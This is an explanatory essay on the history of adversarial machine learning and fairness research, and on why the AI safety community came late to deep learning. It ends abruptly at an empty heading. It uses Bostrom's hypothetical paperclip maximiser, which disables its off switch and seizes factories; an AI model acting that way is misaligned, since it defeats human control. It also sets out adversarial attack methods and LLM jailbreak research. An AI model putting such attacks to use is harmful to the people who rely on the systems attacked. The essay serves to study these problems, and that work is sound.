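# Why fairness and adversarial-robustness researchers worked on deep learning before AI safety researchers did

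## What is being compared, and what needs explaining?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. It became the dominant method in image recognition after a contest in 2012 and has since spread through almost all of artificial intelligence (AI). Three research communities study how such systems can do harm: the AI safety community, fairness researchers, and researchers in adversarial machine learning. People often contrast them by saying that AI safety researchers came late to deep learning, while the other two groups worked inside machine learning and used neural networks from the start.

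### The three communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers whose main motive is to prevent severe harm from future, highly capable AI systems, including human extinction. A typical question for them is how to build a machine that is far more capable than its makers but would still let them switch it off. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the field's first formal work largely to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who used decision theory to reason about advanced AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how the community sustains itself and highlights web forums,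 career advice, forecasting and prize competitions.

Fairness researchers detect, define and try to reduce unjust differences in how automated decisions treat groups or individuals. These harms are already occurring, because banks, courts and employers use such systems. The researchers drew on older work about the social effects of technology, met at a workshop in 2014, and since 2018 have had two conferences, FAccT and AIES. If a bank's model wrongly turns down reliable borrowers more often in one ethnic group than in another, they might ask which error rate the bank should equalise and how much accuracy it should give up to do so. Recent surveys usually count fairness research as part of "AI ethics", a wider field which Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, trace to critical theory, science and technology studies and applied ethics. Figures for AI ethics are therefore only a rough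 guide to fairness research.

Adversarial machine learning, which dates from about 2004, is the study of learning systems whose inputs or training data an opponent manipulates. Its best-known topic is the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model misclassify it. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, give two examples. A few harmless-looking stickers can make a system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and an image classifier confidently labelled a school bus and a fluffy white dog "ostrich" after pixel changes that no person would notice. Researchers in this field want to know how small a change will fool a model, and whether training it differently would make it harder to fool.

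Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Toner and Acharya call it a "fuzzy catch-all" and include adversarial examples in it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also include them in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers in which adversarial attack is one of eight types of safety risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine an even broader definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. Under that definition, fairness and adversarial-robustness researchers would simply be the AI safety researchers who started early, and there would be no separate groups to compare. Defining the AI safety community by its members' main motive avoids this problem, but motives are harder than topics to identify from a list of publications, and a person may have several.

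The groups are still distinct enough to compare. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. However, about half of the authors with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) had written work that matched keywords from both fields. The data also cover only the 2020s, some years after the supposed gap opened.

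### Neural networks, the 2012 result and the venues

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each later layer receives the outputs of the one before it, and the last produces an answer such as "dog". The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. To train the network, a computer shows it a labelled example, measures how wrong the answer was, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (backpropagation). It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples,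 the network can classify photographs it wasn't trained on. Nobody has written down a rule for recognising dogs, and the finished network contains only rows of numbers.

The idea was decades old by 2012, but according to TechSpot, a technology news site, it had lacked large sets of training data and enough computing power. ImageNet, a Stanford project that assembled labelled photographs, supplied the data, and Nvidia's graphics processors supplied the computing power. In autumn 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students in Toronto, had built it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton on a single computer with two Nvidia cards. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a note for the Computer History Museum, writes that today's prevailing approach to AI began with AlexNet.

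The University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved* makes a stronger claim, that very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all of them did afterwards. The statement is loose, and the university is celebrating its own laureate. But if it is even roughly right, ignoring neural networks was normal in machine learning in 2008 and unusual by 2016, and any charge that a community was late has to be judged against that baseline.

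A machine-learning venue is a conference or workshop where machine-learning researchers publish their work and review one another's, such as NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML or ICLR. In *Position*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that these conferences give members peer review, an audience for their results, recognition through awards, and collaborators. They also describe intense pressure on doctoral students to publish there. Venues therefore have some influence over which methods researchers use. ICLR's organisers specifically ask for research on deep learning, so a student who wants to publish there and then get a job has a good reason to train a neural network.

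AI safety has had no comparable conference of its own. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) lists only workshops and panels at larger meetings such as NeurIPS and ICML. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted to the field. They noted that AI safety researchers often release their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

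### The claim, in two parts

The usual contrast contains two claims. The first, a historical claim, is that researchers on fairness and on adversarial examples worked on neural networks from the start. The second, a causal claim, is that they did so because of who they were and where they worked, not because of what they believed about AI. The second could be false even if the first is true. For example, fairness researchers might have taken up neural networks early because they believed such networks would make most of the decisions they cared about. If the first claim is false, there is less of a gap to explain.

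"From the start" is also ambiguous. It can mean from the beginning of a community or from the beginning of the deep-learning boom in 2012. Adversarial machine learning began before AlexNet, so the two meanings require different evidence.

### Three candidate causes

Membership means who belongs to a community, described by their training and skills, which show in their degrees and past papers. Someone who spent a doctorate training image classifiers can quickly set up an experiment on a neural network, while a philosopher or logician has to learn the skills first. Researchers' training does seem to be related to the methods they prefer. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that those in technical areas tended to value studies with human participants less than their colleagues did. The survey concerns a different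 method and a later decade, so it shows only that membership is a plausible cause.

Institutional location covers who employs a community's members, where they publish, who reviews them and where they recruit. Employers and venues are the evidence for it, and both usually appear on the first page of a paper. Location influences researchers through pressure and example. A logician in a computer-science department full of people who train neural networks will hear about AlexNet from colleagues and will meet reviewers who ask for experiments.

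A community's theoretical outlook is its working picture of the systems it worries about and of what would count as a solution. Stated research agendas, such as those MIRI published, are evidence of this outlook. In early AI safety work, the picture centred on the utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value under a fixed goal. In Bostrom's example, the goal is to make paperclips. Such an agent might be able to either run its factory as instructed and make 1,000 clips, or disable its off switch and seize the neighbouring factories, with a 90% chance of making 100,000 clips and a 10% chance of making none. The expected values are 1,000 and 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000 clips, so the agent disables the switch. It can do this without ill will, because its calculation doesn't include what people want.

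The argument doesn't depend on how the agent was built, so a researcher can study it with pencil and paper. Someone who expects future AI to resemble this agent may see little point in experiments on image classifiers, and that outlook could delay work on deep learning.

People disagree about how well the picture fits trained networks. A contributor to the online discussion *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment* distinguishes the idea that powerful agents behave roughly as if they maximised expected utility from the idea that an AI system will have an explicit utility function as soon as it is turned on. The second idea fits neural networks badly, because their weights start out random and training shapes whatever aims emerge. Ben Garfinkel makes a related complaint in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. The toy examples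 assume that human preferences are too nuanced to state precisely and therefore too hard to get into a machine, yet engineers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either. But the picture has some basis in machine learning, since Burden and colleagues point out that agents trained by reinforcement, that is, by rewards for good actions, do typically learn to maximise expected reward.

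A researcher's outlook includes more than a forecast. In October 2013, a participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* guessed that the quickest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but thought that anyone who designed for safety from the beginning would build something very different. So a researcher could expect machine learning to reach human-level AI first and still decline to work on it. Agendas are also an imperfect sign of outlook because what a group chooses to study may reflect its skills or its funders as much as its beliefs.

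The causes are also hard to separate, because people with certain beliefs seek out certain employers, and employers turn some of them away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on AI alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) as "very fringe". If he is right, people's views about AI may have partly determined where they worked, since those with unpopular views would have had a harder time in a university department.

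### Levels of engagement

"Working on deep learning" could mean anything from writing a paragraph in an essay to spending a whole career on it, so it helps to distinguish three levels of engagement. At the first level, members of a community discuss deep learning, for instance in a paper on how trained networks might fail. At the second, members run experiments on trained networks, such as training an agent to play a simulated game and recording when it exploits a flaw in the scoring. At the third, such experiments are the norm, and a newcomer would expect to run them.

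A community's lag at a given level is the time from the ImageNet result of autumn 2012 to the community's first work at that level. For example, a hypothetical group that first discussed deep learning in autumn 2014 and ran its first experiment in autumn 2016 would have a lag of two years at the first level and four at the second. The lag is negative for neural-network research done before 2012. The third level has no single first paper, so dating it requires judgement.

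### What turns on the answer

The remedy depends on the cause. If safety researchers stayed away from deep learning because they had a mistaken picture of AI, it would be useful to question their ideas, and sending the same people to NeurIPS would achieve little. Eric Drexler, who has written on AI safety for years, gives an explanation of this kind. He thinks the field mistook possibilities for inevitabilities and so put its problems in "a dangerously narrow frame". If the cause was who belonged to the community or where it published, better arguments will not help much, and the community should change whom it recruits or where it publishes.

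In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) argues that safety researchers should write for machine-learning conferences. When he told researchers outside universities to do so, they replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and had no time. He concluded that funders should make their money conditional on legible output. One researcher objected in the comments that for some projects the effort would reduce other work by half or more, and by much more if it changed what people chose to work on. Anyone who raises that last worry accepts that a venue can change what its members study, which an explanation by location requires.

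## Did adversarial-robustness research begin with neural networks?

Security researchers started adversarial machine learning in 2004 with attacks on spam filters, which were far simpler than neural networks. In December 2013, deep-learning researchers found the same kind of weakness in neural networks that classify images, and their paper cited none of the security work. Many later papers date the field from 2014, which helps explain why people think it began with neural networks.

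### Spam filters, 2004 to 2007

In the early 2000s, a standard type of spam filter used a method called naive Bayes. It gives each word a number, positive if the word appears more often in spam than in legitimate mail and negative if less often. The filter adds up the numbers for a message and flags it if the total passes a threshold. Spammers soon learned to insert harmless words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers rebuilt the filters by hand, and spammers found new ways around them.

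Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. Every edit costs the spammer something because an altered message sells less, so the spammer's best move is the cheapest set of edits that brings the total down to the threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over. Removing "free" would take off 3 points at a cost of 4, while adding "meeting" and "regards" would take off 1.5 points each at a cost of 1 each. The spammer adds the two words if getting through is worth more than 2. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to compute this move and then built a filter that accounts for it. In their spam experiments, it could greatly outperform an ordinary filter. However, they assumed that each side knew everything about the other, including the numbers inside the filter.

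Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn only by sending messages and seeing which ones got through. They studied linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their attacker starts with one flagged message and one accepted message, and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time. When the classification changes, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker can then measure the other weights relative to that one.

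Lowd and Meek proved that when inputs vary continuously, an attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets past a filter, using a manageable number of queries. They also proved that for yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a word appears, the attacker needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Working out whether a particular word matters at all can be computationally intractable, but an attacker can evade the filter without fully understanding it.

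The rest of this early history comes mainly from *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review by Biggio and Roli, two security researchers who took part in it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning could be secure, and they distinguished attacks on the training data from attacks on the inputs to a finished model. In 2007 NIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. AISec, a workshop series on AI and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017.

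The security branch thus had a presence at a leading machine-learning conference five years before AlexNet. But according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), research on evading trained models had until recently covered only linear classifiers and others with similarly simple decision regions, which left out neural networks. This omission is unsurprising if, as the University of Toronto claims, very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before 2012.

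### Why a linear model is enough

These researchers didn't need neural networks, because the weakness already exists in a linear classifier. Its score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the sum inside a single unit of a neural network. Suppose the classifier answers "yes" when the score is above zero, and an attacker may move each input by at most a small amount ε. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each move then pushes the score up by ε times the size of that weight, so the total shift is

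ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights of average size 0.1, the sizes add up to 100. If ε = 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. An input that scored −0.4 now scores 0.6, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", although no number in the input has changed by more than 0.01. With 10,000 weights of the same average size, the score would rise by 10.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect because most of them cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and each of the 1,000 moves has a random direction, the typical shift is about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03. The deliberate attack's shift is about thirty times larger. This is why a classifier can be accurate on noisy inputs and still fail against an attacker.

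The calculation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, but it doesn't depend on deep learning. Lowd and Meek had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about linear classifiers with continuous inputs, that the attacker should change only the input with the most weight relative to the effort of changing it. The results differ because the two papers measure the attacker's effort differently. Lowd and Meek added up all the changes, which suits a spammer who wants to edit as little as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the largest change to any one input, which suits someone who wants to alter a photograph unnoticed.

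The choice of measure also affects which defence works. Before 2010, security researchers were already training spam filters to spread their weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Spreading the weights doesn't by itself help against an attacker who can change every input slightly, because the shift in the filter's score then depends only on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

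### Neural networks enter the security branch

In 2013 two security researchers, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, built a detector for PDF files that carry malicious code. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a version with a curved decision boundary, and they suggested that the curvature protected it. Biggio and Roli thought the attack did poorly because it was suited to linear models. A linear model's weights fix one best direction of attack for every point, but with a curved boundary the best direction changes from point to point. The attacker has to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each input would change the score, then take a short step and compute it again.

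Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who now included Šrndić and Laskov, tried this on three kinds of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Two were support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. One had a straight boundary and the other a curved one. The third was a neural network with one hidden layer between the input and the output. The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and described each file by how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in it. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file.

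The straight-boundary classifier almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions, and the curved one was somewhat harder to fool. The neural networks seemed much more robust at first only because their scores were nearly flat in many places, which gave the attacker no direction to follow. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones made the attack work on the networks too. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's internals and trained a copy on only 100 files.

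The paper brought neural networks into this line of security research, but not deep learning. It appeared at a conference in September 2013, about a year after AlexNet, but the neural network it tested, one of three models, had only one hidden layer. Its digit experiment, in which a "3" became a "7", attacked only a linear support vector machine, although Biggio and Roli later wrote that the paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms.

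### The deep-learning papers of 2013 and 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues followed three months later with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). One of the seven authors, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to build AlexNet. The team set out to understand what trained networks had learned, not to study security. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer, and expected a meaningful one, such as a different background or a change in an object's shape. The changes they found were almost invisible.

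Their method starts with a correctly classified image x and a wrong label. It searches for the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r that label, while keeping every pixel within the normal brightness range. An exact search is too hard, so they used an approximate one that penalises both the size of the change and the network's error relative to the wrong label. They tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits, on AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion adjustable numbers trained on YouTube images. It worked for every network and every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The "ostrich" images that Toner and Acharya describe are of this kind.

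In the digit experiments in "Intriguing properties of neural networks," random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left one network with 51% accuracy. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. The paper also reports attacks on linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. The most easily fooled of these needed an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the two ordinary networks with hidden layers, at 0.058 and 0.065. So even the paper that made adversarial examples famous contained evidence that the problem wasn't specific to deep networks.

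Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether images made to fool one network would fool another. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and made adversarial examples for a network from the first half. At the smallest distortions, only 5.9% of these fooled a network of the same design from the second half, not far above the 2.4% error caused by random noise of about the same size. When they increased the distortion to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, against less than 3% for noise. This was surprising because the two halves had no images in common. For a network of a different design trained on the first half, the figure at that distortion was 98%. These results mattered for security because an attacker could develop adversarial examples on their own network and use them against someone else's.

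Researchers had no good explanation for this. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, so that random sampling almost never finds them. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers choose nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train, and small changes then add up across thousands of inputs, as in the example above.

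If that is right, the linear attack should work on a deep network with one substitution. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient of J, the measure of error that the network learned to reduce:

change to the input = ε × sign(gradient of J)

The attack needs only one pass through the network because backpropagation already computes gradients, whereas the earlier method needed a long search. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a network with hidden layers. The network assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. Although a change of 0.25 is not tiny, the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. On small colour photographs with ε = 0.1, another network's error rate reached 87.15%.

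Because the attack took little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training. They trained a network on ordinary digits and on freshly attacked versions of them, a procedure called adversarial training. The network's error under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits fell slightly as well. Networks trained with random noise instead still got 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits wrong, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training became one of the field's main defences, but it was only a partial fix, since the trained network still assigned an average probability of 81.4% to its remaining mistakes.

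The linear explanation also accounted for attacks that transfer from one model to another. If networks trained on the same task all partly resemble the same linear classifier, the same changes to an input should push them all in the same direction. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A third, much less linear type of model agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity didn't explain every shared mistake.

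### Was it a rediscovery?

Biggio and Roli complain that work on deep networks kept rediscovering what security researchers already knew. They call the belief that the field began in 2014 the "primary misconception" about it. They have a stake in this, since much of the neglected work is their own, but the reference lists support them. Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cite any of the security papers, although the latter argue at length that linear classifiers have the same flaw.

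| Finding | Security branch | Deep-learning branch |
|---|---|---|
| A few deliberate changes can fool a linear classifier | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004; Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 |
| Following the gradient can fool a nonlinear classifier | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013, on small models | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013, on deep networks |
| An attack made on one model can work on another | Biggio and colleagues, 2013, with the same type of model and new data | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013, also across different designs |
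| A defender can train against the expected attack | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004, on a spam filter | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014, on neural networks |
| Nearly invisible changes can fool a leading image classifier | None before December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 |

The complaint is justified for linear classifiers, where security researchers were about nine years ahead. It is much weaker for gradient attacks on nonlinear models, where the two papers appeared only three months apart. Biggio and Roli themselves call this a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises. Their better examples are more recent. Around 2016, researchers broke a defence for deep networks by attacking a substitute model, essentially as Biggio and colleagues had done with their copied PDF detectors. Others reinvented a step-by-step gradient attack that security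 researchers had already used on other classifiers.

The deep-learning branch did find something new. AlexNet and other leading networks could give different answers for two images that looked identical. Unlike a spammer beating a word filter, this was a surprise, because researchers had assumed that a network good at recognising objects would give the same answer for both. Linear models were already known to have this weakness, and adding layers had not removed it. The deep-learning branch also went further than the security branch by showing that similar examples could fool networks of different designs, trained on different images.

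The two groups also had different aims when they designed attacks. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, to learn how stable a network was. Biggio and Roli point out that a real attacker has no reason to keep the change small and will use any allowed change to make the system as confidently wrong as possible. They recommend measuring how accuracy falls as the attacker gets stronger, which may show that a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary inputs is the worse choice.

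The claim that adversarial-robustness researchers used neural networks from the start is therefore false if "the start" means the beginning of their field in 2004, but much closer to the truth if it means the start of the deep-learning boom. The field's first experiments on deep networks came only a little over a year after AlexNet, but the people who ran them were already training deep networks, so they didn't have to change their methods. The subject didn't require neural networks, since a spam filter has the same weakness.

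### What the field had achieved by 2026

Early work on deep networks gave researchers a precise problem. In a typical version, an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and researchers count how many images the network still gets right. Anyone could attack a proposed defence and compare results. Researchers developed stronger attacks, adversarial training, and certified defences, which come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer.

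The problem remained unsolved in 2019. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) called the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large". Even where a system was more accurate than people on ordinary inputs, an attacker could often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing. The paper treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

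Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) are even more pessimistic in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first released in 2025 and published at ICML in 2026. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr have spent years testing other people's defences. The four researchers write that even resistance to small changes in images, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after more than a decade, and that many evaluations of defences are still not rigorous.

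Their main worry is that the field has since moved to harder problems. Many researchers now study large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, and try to stop people from getting harmful answers from them. A successful attack on an image classifier is easy to define: it hardly changes the picture but makes the classifier mislabel it. A harmful answer has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and that model can also make mistakes or be fooled by an attack. Researchers have also dropped most limits on the attacker, who can use any text and, in some studies, retrain the model.

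Finding the strongest attack has also become harder. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a computer can follow the gradient, but text consists of separate words and symbols. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. Defenders who can't search for the worst case automatically can't train against it, so they tend to train against known attacks. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes published results hard to repeat.

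Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that problems may look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying images correctly, since a model should not give instructions for making explosives in any context, while a classifier has to recognise a cat in one picture and reject it in another. They reply to the second view that the same dangerous information can take many forms, including a series of harmless-looking answers.

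Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of ordinary attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the most determined attackers. They want researchers to state whether a paper is meant to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. For the second purpose, they recommend small, well-defined problems like the one with bounded pixel changes, even though researchers have worked on that one since 2013 without solving it.

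## Did fairness research begin with neural networks?

Fairness research didn't begin with neural networks either. Psychologists who studied exams and job tests worked out many of its definitions of fairness between 1966 and 1976, using linear equations. Computer scientists took up the subject around 2008 with if-then rules and simple classifiers. Their description of the workshop they organised at NIPS in 2014 didn't mention neural networks. The first fairness papers to train them appeared in late 2015, about three years after AlexNet.

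### Test bias, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers with 15 or more staff and federally funded universities from discriminating by race. People soon asked whether admission and hiring tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed and compares it with fairness research in machine learning.

A test works much like a simple model in which each question is an input and the score is usually a sum of the answers, sometimes weighted. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, fitted a straight line to predict college grades from test scores. She called a test biased if the line's predictions for some group were consistently too high or too low. For example, if the line predicts a grade of 3.1 for everyone who scores 600, but students from one group with that score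 average 3.3, the test underrates that group. When Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges, she found little evidence of bias.

Robert Thorndike objected that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He wanted the number of people accepted from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. Richard Darlington had already proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership. Computer scientists had a similar argument in 2016 about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

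Work on these definitions stopped soon after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell blame the number of competing definitions, since researchers had no agreed way to choose among them. Several researchers had concluded that each definition carries a value judgement that statistics can't settle, and a more powerful model would not have settled it either.

### Data mining and fair classifiers, 2008 to 2013

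Data mining is the search for patterns in large databases. In *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) looked for discrimination in if-then rules that a computer extracts from past decisions. Suppose a bank has given a bad rating to 25% of applicants from a city, but to 75% of the black applicants from that city. Adding "black" to the rule's conditions makes a bad rating three times as likely. The method flags a rule when this ratio exceeds a limit, which a law or regulator might set. It also looks for indirect discrimination, in which a rule uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

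In *Classifying without Discriminating* (2009), Kamiran and Calders tried to correct the data before training a classifier on it. Say a bank approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Their method ranks everyone with naive Bayes, the technique behind early spam filters, then relabels the ten rejected women closest to approval as "approved" and the ten approved men closest to rejection as "rejected", so that both groups have 50 approvals. A classifier trained on the new labels should discriminate less. In 2010, Calders and Verwer published three modified versions of naive Bayes, and Kamiran, Calders and a colleague adapted decision trees, which sort people through a series of simple questions.

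Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, didn't train a model at all. They wanted a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly, and wrote this as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the most useful decisions that satisfy the condition for every pair. Choosing d is the hard part, and the researchers left it to regulators, experts or public debate.

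Three of them, Cynthia Dwork, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, joined two others in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), which did train a model. It places a small number of reference points, called prototypes, among the applicants and describes each person only by how close they are to each prototype. It then predicts the outcome with a weighted sum of these values. Training reduces a total penalty:

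L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_y penalizes wrong predictions, L_x penalizes losing information about the applicants, and L_z penalizes prototypes that attract a larger share of one group than of the other. The researchers choose the three A's, which set how much each penalty counts. If every prototype attracts equal shares of both groups, the groups get the same average prediction, because a prediction depends only on the prototypes.

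The design somewhat resembles a network with one hidden layer, but the team presented it as a form of clustering and compared it with logistic regression and naive Bayes. They did this in 2013, when four of the five authors were at the University of Toronto, where AlexNet had been developed the year before.

### The 2014 workshop

Moritz Hardt, then at IBM Research, and Solon Barocas, then at Princeton, organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. It was part of NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. In the workshop's official description, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), they wrote that they were responding to a White House report on big data, which had called for more technical expertise to stop discrimination.

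The organizers of the fairness workshop asked machine-learning researchers four questions. How can a classifier be accurate without discriminating, and what would count as a formal definition of fairness? How can it be expressive but still easy to interpret? Will it stay accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on? Can anyone test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy? None of these questions is specific to neural networks, and a preference for interpretable classifiers counts against using neural networks. The workshop book for NIPS (2014) lists a separate deep learning workshop on the same day, with four adjoining rooms to the fairness workshop's one.

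The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who spoke on the closing panel, gave a detailed account of the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. None of the talks she describes was about neural networks, but she missed the first two talks of the day and part of the third.

In the third, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft urged computer scientists to look at the smaller data sets inside a large one, where average patterns may not hold, according to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Hardt had made a related point that autumn in *How big data is unfair* (2014), which explained to a general audience why machine learning isn't fair by default. One of his reasons was that a minority supplies fewer examples by definition, so a model may learn patterns that are right for the majority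 and wrong for everyone else. That can happen with any model that learns from examples.

Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed an encrypted record that would prove that an organisation had applied the same procedure to everyone. O'Neil said it didn't really matter which algorithm the organisation used. Sorelle Friedler described a method she had worked on with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, which ranks people within their own group and keeps only the ranking. A woman at the 90th percentile of women then counts the same as a man at the 90th percentile of men. The team published the method in 2015, with tests using logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes.

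Michael Tschantz's talk was about Google's advertising system, whose inner workings he couldn't see. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta had built AdFisher, a tool that runs experiments on the system with simulated users. In one experiment, the users differed only in whether their gender was set to "male" or "female" in their Google settings. All of them visited job-hunting websites and then a news site, where AdFisher recorded the advertisements. In slides for the US Federal Trade Commission, Anupam Datta reported that an advertisement for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,816 times for the simulated men and 311 times for the simulated women.

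If the two groups were the same size, the women's rate was 17% of the men's. American regulators often treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 0.000006. But the experiment couldn't show whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. O'Neil noted that the advertisements were really for coaching, and asked how much such a result means when Google keeps changing its algorithm.

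The 2015 workshop, held at ICML, was similar. Its twelve invited speakers (ICML, 2015) included Ruggieri, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on if-then rules, and Toshihiro Kamishima, who had added a fairness penalty to logistic regression. Several others came from Krishna Gummadi's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, which was adding fairness constraints to logistic regression and support vector machines. In his slides on discrimination, Gummadi defined disparate impact as a difference between groups in the fraction of people who get a good or bad outcome, which anyone can measure from a list of the outcomes.

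### Why the type of model didn't matter

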